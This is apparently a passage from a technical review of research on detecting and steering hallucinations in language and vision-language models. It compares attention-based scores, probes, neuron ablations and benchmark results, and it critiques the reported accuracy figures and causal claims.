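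Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the most attended image tokens to find the word each token most resembles. When the model wrote "suitcase" and the photograph contained one, the tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that decoded to nothing like a phone. Their detector, the Logit-Lens Consistency Check, compares the object's name with the decoded words, allowing for synonyms, and flags the object if they don't match.

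Wang and colleagues also masked the most attended patches in the photograph and had the model write the caption again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. A typical one was a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. In the remaining third, the model still named the object but its attention moved to other patches, as when it described a microwave in a kitchen that had none. They conclude that the first kind of error comes from ambiguous visual evidence and the second from expectations about what belongs in a scene.

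The distinction is plausible, and it would explain why no single attention score detects every error. The 2:1 ratio is less certain, because masking part of a photograph can change the whole caption. A hallucinated bowl might disappear only because the model never wrote the sentence that mentioned it. Masking an equal number of random patches would show how often this happens.

### Scattered attention and poor matches

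Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, argue that a real object should have a definite place in the image. A hallucinated object may collect small amounts of attention from many unrelated patches, which can add up to a fairly high total. They use two measures for each layer.

The Attention Dispersion Score first averages the attention map over heads and keeps the top 10% of patches. It joins neighbouring patches into groups and discards the small groups, which are often attention sinks. The score is then

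ADS = (1 − m) · E

Here m is the attention on the remaining groups. E is the entropy of the attention on the patches outside the top 10%, scaled so that 0 means it all falls on one patch and 1 means it is spread evenly. For example, a real object with m = 0.08 and E = 0.80 would score 0.74, and a hallucinated one with m = 0.02 and E = 0.90 would score 0.88.

As written, the formula doesn't let m exceed the image's total share of attention, which averages about a tenth in LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. The score therefore consists mostly of the entropy term, and the rest depends partly on the total that the score was supposed to replace.

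The other measure, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency, uses hidden states instead of attention. It calculates the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the object's name and the hidden state of every image patch, then averages the highest 5%. If a television is in the photograph, the hidden states of some patches should resemble the one at the word "television". This is related to the logit-lens check, but it compares the hidden states directly instead of turning them into words.

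A classifier receives both measures from every layer, or about 64 numbers for LLaVA-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on captions of 3,600 COCO photographs and tested it on 400, with labels from GPT-4o. It scored 88 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 94 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94 on InternVL2.5-8B.

Their main comparison lists SVAR at only 75, 68 and 87 on the same models, which would make their method a large improvement. But the paper's supplement lists SVAR at 85, 88 and 86, which cuts the method's lead on LLaVA-1.5 from 13 points to about 3. Their version of SVAR is also a network trained on attention to the image, not the simple sum, and Jiang and colleagues reported 90.2 for that kind of detector.

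They also tried yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in this image?", where only 217 of 3,556 answers were wrong. The new classifier's AUROC fell to 75, and the SVAR network scored 37, which is worse than guessing. These low scores may reflect the shortage of errors in the training data more than the limits of attention as a signal.

### How the scores compare

The table lists results on LLaVA-1.5-7B captions of COCO photographs. The research groups used different samples and labelled objects differently, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

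| Detector | AUROC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| SVAR, simple sum | 74 | Jiang and colleagues |
| SVAR, simple sum | 81.5 | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues |
| Trained network on attention to the image | 90.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Trained network on attention to the image | 75 or 85 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| PAS | 84.2 | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues |
| Internal confidence (logit lens on all patches) | 75.1 | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues |
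| Internal confidence (logit lens on all patches) | 85 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Dispersion and grounding scores | 88 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 81.7 | *HaloProbe* |
| HaloProbe | 93.5 | *HaloProbe* |

The same method's score can differ by ten points or more between papers, which is as large as most of the improvements the papers claim. Only the trained detectors clearly beat the detector that counts words. HaloProbe's results are the only ones in the table that include a test that balances position, so position may account for an unknown part of the other scores.

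### Ensembles of probes

Plain probes also work on vision-language models, and Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) combine many of them in *EnsemHalDet*. They train one logistic regression on the output of each attention head and one on the hidden state of each layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. They use a validation set to pick the 30 best head probes and the 10 best layer probes. From these, they build an ensemble by repeatedly adding the probe that helps most, up to ten probes. A final logistic regression combines the outputs of the selected probes.

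They tested this on questions about images from two benchmarks, CRAG-MM and MMMU-Pro, and counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini judged that it didn't match the reference. This includes any wrong answer, such as an error of reasoning or general knowledge, not just invented objects. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. MHAD is an existing detector that trains one network on selected internal values. Its row shows the version that uses attention outputs.

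| Detector | CRAG-MM: Llama-3.2-11B | CRAG-MM: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CRAG-MM: Pixtral-12B | MMMU-Pro: Llama-3.2-11B | MMMU-Pro: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU-Pro: Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 81.7 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 79.1 |
| MHAD, attention outputs | 85.0 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 87.0 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| Ensemble, hidden states | 86.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Ensemble, both | 84.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 80.2 |

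The ensembles beat SAPLMA by a wide margin on some models, but their lead over MHAD is usually a point or less. The test sets contain only about 390 and 170 answers, and most scores vary by one to five points between runs, so most of these small leads could be due to chance.

The baselines don't include SVAR, PAS or any other score for attention to the image, so the results don't show whether an ensemble of probes is better than those scores. A fair comparison would run both on the same captions, with position held fixed.

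### Wrong colours and wrong relations

A caption can also correctly name an object in the image but get its colour or material wrong, which is called attribute hallucination. Total attention to the image would probably be a poor way to detect these errors, because a model that calls a red car blue may still be attending to the car.

*HaloProbe* offers some evidence that internal signals can help. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes yes-or-no questions about attributes and about relations between objects, it gave its detector LLaVA-1.5's answer as an extra input and let the detector decide whether to keep that answer. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 88.1% on attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% on relations. These figures combine the detector with the model's own answers, and they don't show which signals were responsible. A wrong colour could come from misreading the right patch or from an expectation,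 such as that bananas are yellow, and a correction that works in both cases doesn't distinguish between them.

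## Whether the detected features cause the hallucination

A detector only needs a signal that accompanies errors, but many of the researchers discussed so far also suggest that the heads, neurons or features they found help produce those errors. The evidence for this is mixed. Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma refuse questions. Scaling H-Neurons made models more or less compliant without clearly changing how often they were wrong. ReDeEP's interventions mainly showed what correct answers depend on.

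### What a causal claim requires

Suppose a neuron is more active before wrong answers than before right ones. To show that it helps to cause the wrong answers, an experiment should meet four conditions:

1. Changing the neuron's activity changes the hallucination rate.
2. The same change to comparable random neurons does not.
3. A larger change has a larger effect.
4. Correct answers and fluent writing survive the change.

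A test of whether the detected features cause hallucination has to measure the hallucination rate itself. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures truthfulness by the margin between answers, which can shift without changing the answer the model gives.

Random neurons are a fair comparison only if they are in the same layers as the neurons being tested and are changed in the same way. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), each result has a control group of 12 random neurons spread over the same layers. The researchers also measured how much their results varied from computational noise alone, and wrote down their decision rules before each step. To test a direction in the hidden states, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a comparison with random directions of the same size, which shows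 whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

An intervention can also lower the measured error rate by breaking the model. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) describes an ablation in Liquid, a vision-language model, that cut the share of "yes" answers to questions about objects in images from 78% to 0%. The score improved, but the ablated model produced no output when asked an open-ended question.

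A steering method that corrects some errors can still lower overall accuracy if the model is usually right. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), one method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards (24%) and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections (6%), a net gain because misses were so common. If a model were wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, the same rates would fix 24 answers and break 54.

### Prediction without causation

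A classifier will use any feature that tends to occur with the label. If a model invents most of its answers about obscure treaties, a feature that fires on diplomacy will predict errors, but silencing it won't give the model the facts it lacks. A feature can also register an error that the model has already made, which is the idea behind SAPLMA. Removing such a feature would not correct the false sentence. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), probes generally predicted the correctness of the final answer better as the model wrote more of its reasoning, as expected if part of the signal arises after the error.

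In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured how much of a probe's direction the model uses. They applied the probe from *Truth is Universal* to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and ranked sparse-autoencoder features in two ways, by their alignment with the probe and by their importance to the model's output. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

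A probe can mix features that the model uses with many that it doesn't, and the probe's weights alone aren't enough to tell which are which. It is also easier to change a model's output than to make it correct.

### Neurons behind fake citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, make the strongest claim that the detected features cause hallucinations. They had nine models write references from memory on 50 computer science topics, and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers. A language model with web search rechecked any reference that didn't fully match, and two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 verdicts. When asked for 15 references at a time, every model got the authors right less than 14% of the time.

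They then looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in each field, using CETT, the same measure of a neuron's contribution that Gao and colleagues used to find H-Neurons. Their method addresses the instability that Cavus and colleagues found in such searches. They added a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, refitted the classifier 20 times on random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. Depending on the field, this left between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met both criteria.

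To test for causation, they multiplied the chosen neurons' activations by a factor while the model wrote about 100 references per condition. The table gives the percentage of references that were correct in the field the neurons were chosen for. The last column shows the effect of setting the same number of random neurons to zero.

| Field | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Unchanged | Factor 2 | Factor 4 | Random neurons at 0 |
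|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 82.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 23.7 | 24.2 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 46.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 35.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 55.2 | 57.3 | 54.6 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplification gives the clearest pattern, with accuracy falling in all five fields at a factor of 2 and falling further at 4. However, Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, and quadrupling enough neurons of any kind might do similar damage. Quadrupling the title neurons also cut author accuracy to 0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a problem with titles. The only check on fluency was that the output still had the right JSON format. Quadrupling the DOI neurons had a more selective effect, lowering DOI accuracy by 16.5 points while year and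 venue accuracy rose by 9 and 11 points.

The suppression results matter more for the claim that these neurons cause the model's ordinary errors, but they are weak evidence for it. Suppressing the neurons raised accuracy by about six points for titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. The average gain was one point. With 100 references, a gain of six points could easily be due to chance.

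Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison with random neurons, where the average advantage is 8.6 points (p = 0.062). But 7.6 of those points come from the damage done by silencing random neurons. Silencing at most one neuron in 8,000 at random lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is oddly large and raises doubts about how stable the measurements are. The experiment suggests that the neurons can produce errors when pushed far above their normal activity, but it provides much less evidence about whether they do so at their normal activity.

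### Steering along a probe's direction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct errors by shifting hidden states along the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. To get this direction for each model, they subtracted the average hidden state for right answers from the average for wrong ones, at the layer where a probe worked best. They then added the direction to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

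Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Steering the last layer instead gave the same result, as did sampling the model's words at random.

This exact zero is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 of the questions wrong, and Kim and colleagues found that most errors of this kind disappear under some rewording of the question, so even a random disturbance might be expected to fix one or two. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed at all, how many right answers became wrong, or what steering along a random direction does. Their probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so the direction may not have captured much. They suggest that either the direction accompanies hallucination without causing it or steering one layer at one position is too limited, and say that their experiments can't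 tell which.

Most other attempts had similar results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe's weights, the difference between averages and three small trained add-ons. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small.

The main exception is *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 along the difference between the average states for hallucinated and correct answers. Steering away from hallucination raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions and steering towards it lowered accuracy, with a total swing of 5.8 points. Ten random directions produced no trend and kept accuracy between 32.1% and 34.2%, while both ends of the mean-difference sweep fell outside that range. Steering along the probe's weight direction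 had almost no effect. This result meets more of the conditions than any other here, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and choosing among listed answers is easier to influence than recalling a fact.

### Readable signals in medical models

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ran a better-controlled test on three 7-billion-parameter medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered questions from four medical datasets, and a plain probe on one layer's neuron activations detected wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86.

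The signal was spread across many neurons. Selected neurons beat random ones only in groups smaller than about 50. A probe on 500 random neurons did nearly as well as the best probe, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. A sparse classifier like the one Gao used to find the H-Neurons kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, while Gao's kept about nine in the same Llama model.

The steering experiments used three interventions: changing the neurons with the highest CETT scores, moving the hidden activations along their main direction of variation, and moving them along the difference between the averages for hallucinated and correct answers. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a zero-strength intervention. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just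 includes zero. Stronger steering had no more effect on correctness than weaker steering. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

Some of these tests had little chance of finding anything. In one dataset, the models were wrong on only 2% to 7% of questions, which left fewer than 50 errors in several test sets. The result is more reliable on the harder datasets.

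The detection scores may also overstate how well the probe detects wrong answers. Meditron-7B was wrong on 71% to 74% of the questions in two exam datasets, but only 5% in the easiest dataset. A probe trained on the combined data can therefore score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested the probe on each exam dataset separately, Meditron's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the combined data to 0.61 on one and 0.58 on the other. Steering a signal that partly encodes the type of exam would probably not correct the model's answers.

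### The angle between detecting and steering directions

The direction that best reveals a behaviour may differ from the one that best changes it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured the angle between the two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model usually invents one. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones.

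Both directions come from the output matrix, in which each token has a row that raises its score. The detecting direction is the average of the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". The steering direction is the same calculation with refusing words such as "cannot" and compliant ones such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.02, so the detecting and steering directions are related, but only slightly. A second detecting direction, the difference between average hidden states for invented and real names, had a cosine of −0.06 with the steering direction. It was also nearly at right angles to the first detecting direction (cosine 0.11), although both detecting directions separate invented names from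 real ones almost perfectly.

A direction in a model's hidden states can perfectly detect invented names without affecting whether the model refuses to answer. Suppose hidden states have two entries, with real names at (0, 0) and invented names at (2, 2). Either entry alone identifies the invented names, so the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect detectors. If refusal depends only on the second entry, pushing the hidden state along (1, 0) will never produce a refusal.

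Adding the difference of averages to Gemma's hidden states made it invent more answers. Adding the detecting direction built from opening words worked fairly well, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%, so the "failed control" in the title is too strong. Galeone and colleagues then rotated that direction 15 degrees towards the steering direction:

new direction = cos 15° · d + sin 15° · r′

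Here d is the detecting direction, scaled to length 1, and r′ is the part of the steering direction at right angles to d, also scaled to length 1. The rotation reduces the angle with the steering direction from 83 to 68 degrees, so the cosine rises from 0.12 to 0.37.

On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a made-up treaty. The model switched from a right answer to a refusal on only one of 55 questions about real things. The intervention is useful, but the test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it can't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

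The angle is less informative than it looks. The word lists for the two directions both include "I" and "The", which accounts for some of the alignment. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar angle (78 degrees) but refuses invented names without any steering. Galeone and colleagues also studied whether Gemma wraps JSON output in code formatting. One direction both detected and controlled this habit, but a detector built from average hidden states was nearly at right angles to that direction. They conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

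### Runs that split from one prompt

When right and wrong answers come from different questions, differences between them may come from the questions rather than the errors. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing runs of the same prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, choosing its words with some randomness. It gave at least two correct and two hallucinated completions for 27 of the prompts. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the right answer, and sometimes with Yangon. The model's internal states are identical across runs until it picks its first word, so any difference starts there.

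Akarlar then used activation patching, replacing the hidden state at the first new word of a hallucinated run with the one from a correct run, and vice versa. Each patch changed one layer, with 24 trials per layer.

| Intervention | Outcome counted | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state copied into a hallucinated run | Answer becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Hallucinated state copied into a correct run | Answer becomes hallucinated | 87.5% | 68.5% |

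Akarlar compares hallucination to a valley that is easy to fall into and hard to climb out of. Copying correct states over four successive words corrected 33.3% of runs at layer 20, compared with 12.5% for one word. This fits the idea that correcting a hallucination takes sustained intervention.

The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. Without any patch, rerunning the prompts gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so this small model probably tends to answer wrongly by default. Almost any disturbance might then spoil a correct run. Copying one correct run's state into another would test this, but Akarlar ran controls only for corrections. In those controls, patching in a correct state from a different prompt fixed 12.5% of runs, and so did patching in a state from another hallucinated run.

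The 33.3% is also the best of 28 layers with 24 trials each, so it is probably too high. Three of the paper's experiments used the same setting, a patch at layer 20 on the first new word, and gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. The average correction rate of 16% is barely above the controls.

The experiment supports the more modest claim that the model sometimes has the right answer available but loses it through one unlucky random choice, after which it rarely recovers. Because the error in such a run begins with that choice, no feature present beforehand can explain why the two runs differ.

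### Explanations for failed control

One explanation is redundancy, which may also account for the tiny effects of silencing H-Neurons. The medical models fit this explanation well, since so many of their neurons carry the signal. But steering along a direction in the hidden states changes all the signal-carrying neurons in a layer at once, and this also failed in the medical models. Redundancy can explain that failure only if later layers recompute the signal. There is some evidence that they do. In preliminary experiments, Akarlar removed a direction that predicted hallucination with about 80% accuracy, and the signal returned within two or three generation steps.

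The interventions may also be too crude or come too late. Most change one layer by a fixed amount for every question. Timing may explain why two results on Gemma 2 2B appear to conflict. Ferrando and colleagues produced refusals almost every time with a feature from around layer 9. Galeone and colleagues amplified a similar feature at layer 22 of 26, up to fiftyfold, and saw no increase in refusals. By layer 22, attention may already have moved the relevant information from the name to the end of the prompt. The two groups also scaled their interventions differently, which could also explain the difference.

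The experiments also differed in what they counted as success. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers, whereas the successful experiments on unknown names counted refusals. Steering along a single direction can make a model more cautious, but it probably can't supply the name of a capital that the model never learned. For questions the model can't answer, refusal is therefore the best outcome that steering could achieve.

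The third explanation is that many of the detected features accompany errors without causing them. This is the most convincing explanation of the failures with probe directions, given the results of Tiwari and colleagues and the drop in Meditron's scores within a single exam. Akarlar's data also support it. A probe on the hidden state at the end of a prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate on that prompt, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was −0.05 among prompts about fictitious things and −0.20 among prompts with a false premise, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise the kind of prompt.

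Fairly demanding tests support the claim that features for unfamiliar names cause models to refuse, and so can prevent some invented answers. But none of these studies has shown that suppressing a feature makes a model give many more correct answers.

### Whether a detector needs causal features

A detector that only flags answers for checking doesn't need features that cause hallucinations. If a signal reliably accompanies errors, a system can use it to decide when to withhold an answer, search for documents or ask a person, without changing the signal itself. Roy and colleagues recommend pairing probes with steps like these, and note that a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything.

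Repairing hallucinations requires features that cause them, because changing a feature that merely accompanies errors does nothing useful. Repair also needs better evidence than detection, because an intervention applied to every answer can spoil correct ones, whereas a false alarm wastes only a little time.

Whether a feature causes hallucinations may also matter when a detector is used on unfamiliar inputs. A probe that has learned to recognise hard exam questions, for example, can fail on questions from another source. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) found that features with a causal role in solving a task predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs more reliably than other features. The reasoning is that the model's success depends on these features, so they should stay informative for as long as it uses them.

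Even if a feature causes hallucinations on some inputs, the model may use different features on others. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that operate websites and sometimes refer to page elements that don't exist. Steering along a probe's direction fixed some of these errors but broke some correct actions. When the researchers reused the same direction with a different prompt format, the results differed consistently between the two formats at every steering strength. They concluded that the direction's effect depended on the prompt format it came from.

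## Accuracy compared with probes on raw hidden states

Papers that introduce a mechanism-based detector usually compare it with a plain probe, but the researchers who developed the detector also choose the probe's layer, training data and settings. The comparison is more informative when a third party runs both kinds of detector on the same answers with the same labels. Few groups have done this, and none has covered all the signals described so far.

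### The OpenHalDet benchmark

Two of the 16 detectors that Li and colleagues tested, EigenScore and ICR Probe, come close to being mechanism-based. ICR Probe is a small trained network whose inputs combine attention maps with the changes each layer makes to the hidden state. The table compares both detectors with SAPLMA and with perplexity, which needs neither labels nor access to hidden states. The scores are AUROC percentages, averaged over eight question-answering datasets and then over all 17 datasets.

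| Model | Questions: EigenScore | Questions: ICR Probe | Questions: perplexity | Questions: SAPLMA | All: EigenScore | All: ICR Probe | All: perplexity | All: SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 60.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.5 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 80.9 | 60.9 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 75.7 |
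| Qwen3-14B | 59.8 | 60.3 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 68.6 | 73.3 |

SAPLMA has the highest score for every model. On question answering, it beats perplexity by 5 to 14 points, and perplexity beats both EigenScore and ICR Probe by 6 to 15. Li and colleagues found the same order on Llama-3.3-70B, where the averages over seven datasets are 75.7 for SAPLMA, 71.8 for perplexity, 63.1 for EigenScore and 58.1 for ICR Probe.

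The benchmark may understate EigenScore's accuracy. Its version samples five answers instead of ten, averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens instead of taking the last one, and uses the last saved layer instead of the middle one. The smaller sample and the later layer probably lower the scores, since the originally reported scores were much higher. But Chatterjee and colleagues also got low scores with five samples, so the original figures may be hard to reproduce.

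ICR Probe's low scores are also suspicious. The method was developed on HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, yet with Llama-3.1-8B it scores only 54 to 65 on those four datasets in the benchmark. A trained classifier should do better on them, so the reimplementation may be faulty.

SAPLMA's lead in the benchmark is probably a little larger than it looks. By default, the benchmark applies SAPLMA to the last available layer, although Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layers nearer the middle. Li and colleagues also choose the direction of each score on the test set, so they report an AUROC of 42 as 58, and no reported score is below 50. This can only raise a score, and it mainly helps detectors that are close to chance.

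SAPLMA's lead over perplexity depends on having enough labels. In an efficiency test, Li and colleagues ran the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B with at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which leaves about 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 58.3 and perplexity's was 77.3. With the full data, SAPLMA averages 72.5 on the same four datasets and perplexity 67.3. The small run had only about 20 test answers per dataset, so its scores are rough, but noise alone probably doesn't explain a 19-point gap. Perplexity is probably the better choice for someone with a few dozen labelled answers.

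EigenScore beats SAPLMA in some settings. It scores 82.0 to SAPLMA's 77.2 on mathematics with Qwen3-14B, and 77.4 to 73.2 on code with Llama-3.2-3B. However, one of the two code datasets has only 33 test programs, and SAPLMA's 95% confidence interval on it runs from 56 to 94. EigenScore also took 434 seconds per 100 examples, while SAPLMA took under five.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that plain probes beat these two detectors, as implemented, when labels are plentiful. It doesn't include *Lookback Lens*, the other detectors that measure attention to a passage, or any detector built on sparse-autoencoder features or single neurons, so it can't show whether plain probes beat mechanism-based detectors as a group.

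### Adding attention statistics to a probe

*FlashAttention with Statistics* covers part of that gap. The researchers had four frozen Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, process a passage, a question and an answer that another model had usually written. They recorded several sets of numbers and trained a logistic regression on each set to predict whether the passage supports the answer. The sets that matter most here are:

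- seven simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the entropy, averaged over a few induction heads
- sink values, which resemble INTRYGUE's sink rate but come from every head in every layer, compressed to 64 numbers
- hidden states from one middle layer, also compressed to 64 numbers.

The third set makes a plain probe. The table gives AUROC as a percentage on three datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen3 model | Seven attention statistics | Sink values | Hidden states | Sink values and hidden states |
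|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.6B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| | 1.7B | 84.7 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| | 4B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| | 8B | 85.6 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| HaluBench, filtered | 0.6B | 62.7 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| | 1.7B | 63.6 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 84.6 |
| | 4B | 65.2 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| | 8B | 66.0 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.6B | 64.2 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
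| | 1.7B | 65.3 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| | 4B | 66.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| | 8B | 64.5 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

Sink values and hidden states score nearly the same. Sink values score higher in eight of the 12 rows, and the gap is never more than about three points. Adding sink values to the hidden states raises the score in every row, by between 0.2 and 3.5 points, so attention seems to add a little information that the probe misses. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which uses one untuned layer, while the sink values come from all layers.

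The researchers ran their main tests on F1. In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, the feature set with the best F1 includes attention, but so do six of the nine sets they tried, and in one case the winner leads by only 0.671 to 0.670. They report a significant gain from attention in six of the 12 combinations. In two of those six, attention improved only a detector that used next-token probabilities, so it significantly improved a probe on hidden states in four of the 12. When a detector already had both hidden states and token probabilities, adding the seven simple statistics gave no significant gain in any combination.

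A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, prompted to judge whether each answer was hallucinated, scored an AUROC of 90.9 on the RAGTruth questions, higher than every trained detector. It scored 85.9 on HaluBench and 78.6 on TRIVIA+, where the best combinations of sink values and hidden states scored higher.

### What attention statistics cost

A probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. Attention weights are harder to obtain because fast implementations never store them. The full set of weights for one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte for an input of 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

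Most of the statistics can be computed without storing all the attention weights. To get its weights for one token, a head takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the exponentials are 2, 4 and 2 for three passage tokens and 2 for one answer token. The sum is 10, so the passage gets 8/10, or 0.8, of the attention. A program can process the tokens in small groups, keep one running total for the passage and another for all tokens, and divide at the end. This is enough for the lookback ratio, and the same approach works for entropy and the largest weight.

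Sink values take more computation because they add up the weights that one position receives from many answer tokens. Each token has its own total, which the program knows only after going through all of that token's scores, so it has to compute the scores twice. TOHA's distance measure still needs the full set of weights.

With this approach, collecting the statistics behind five published detectors from every head of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the running time for an input of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for one of 35,000. For Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% and 6%, because the software adds a roughly fixed delay of 47 to 60 milliseconds, which is a larger share of a small model's running time. The saving is largest in memory. For a 785-token answer in an input of 7,200 tokens, the usual method added 2.1 gigabytes and half a second, while the new one added 23 megabytes and about a twentieth of a second.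 The current version works only on finished answers, so it can't yet detect hallucinations while the model is still writing.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer hidden states for long inputs, at least for detectors that need only these statistics.

### Published attention detectors on six kinds of text

The same researchers also tested how well published attention detectors carry over between the six sources in HaluBench, which include medical questions, financial filings and trivia. Qwen3-8B processed all the answers. For each detector that needs fitting, they used about 150 labelled answers from one source to choose a setting, such as a layer or a few heads, and then tested the detector on all six. The table averages AUROC over the six choices of fitting source.

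| Detector | Tested on the same source | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sink rate alone | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| *LLM-Check* attention score | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| *Lookback Lens*, simplified | 0.66 | 0.51 |

RAUQ isn't fitted to any data, so it can't lose accuracy from being fitted to one dataset and tested on another. INTRYGUE's only setting is the number of induction heads. Its scores vary widely around their average, from about 0.9 on RAGTruth and HaluEval to 0.4 on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic over the passage. The DROP score is worse than guessing, which is consistent with INTRYGUE's false alarms on answers that a model has to work out instead of copying. No detector scored above 0.53 on the financial filings.

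*Lookback Lens* falls to chance, but the version tested averages the ratios of at most ten heads instead of learning a weight for each one. The test sets are also small, at 138 to 166 answers each. Most of these detectors transfer poorly, but the test doesn't include a plain probe, so it doesn't show whether one would do better.

### Datasets that give the answer away

Two thirds of HaluBench's 14,900 answers come from HaluEval, where most correct answers are short names and most hallucinated ones are long sentences. The number of words in an answer separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.970. On all of HaluBench, a classifier that scores an answer by its words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.842. Its input did not include the passage or the question, so it could not check whether the passage supported the answer.

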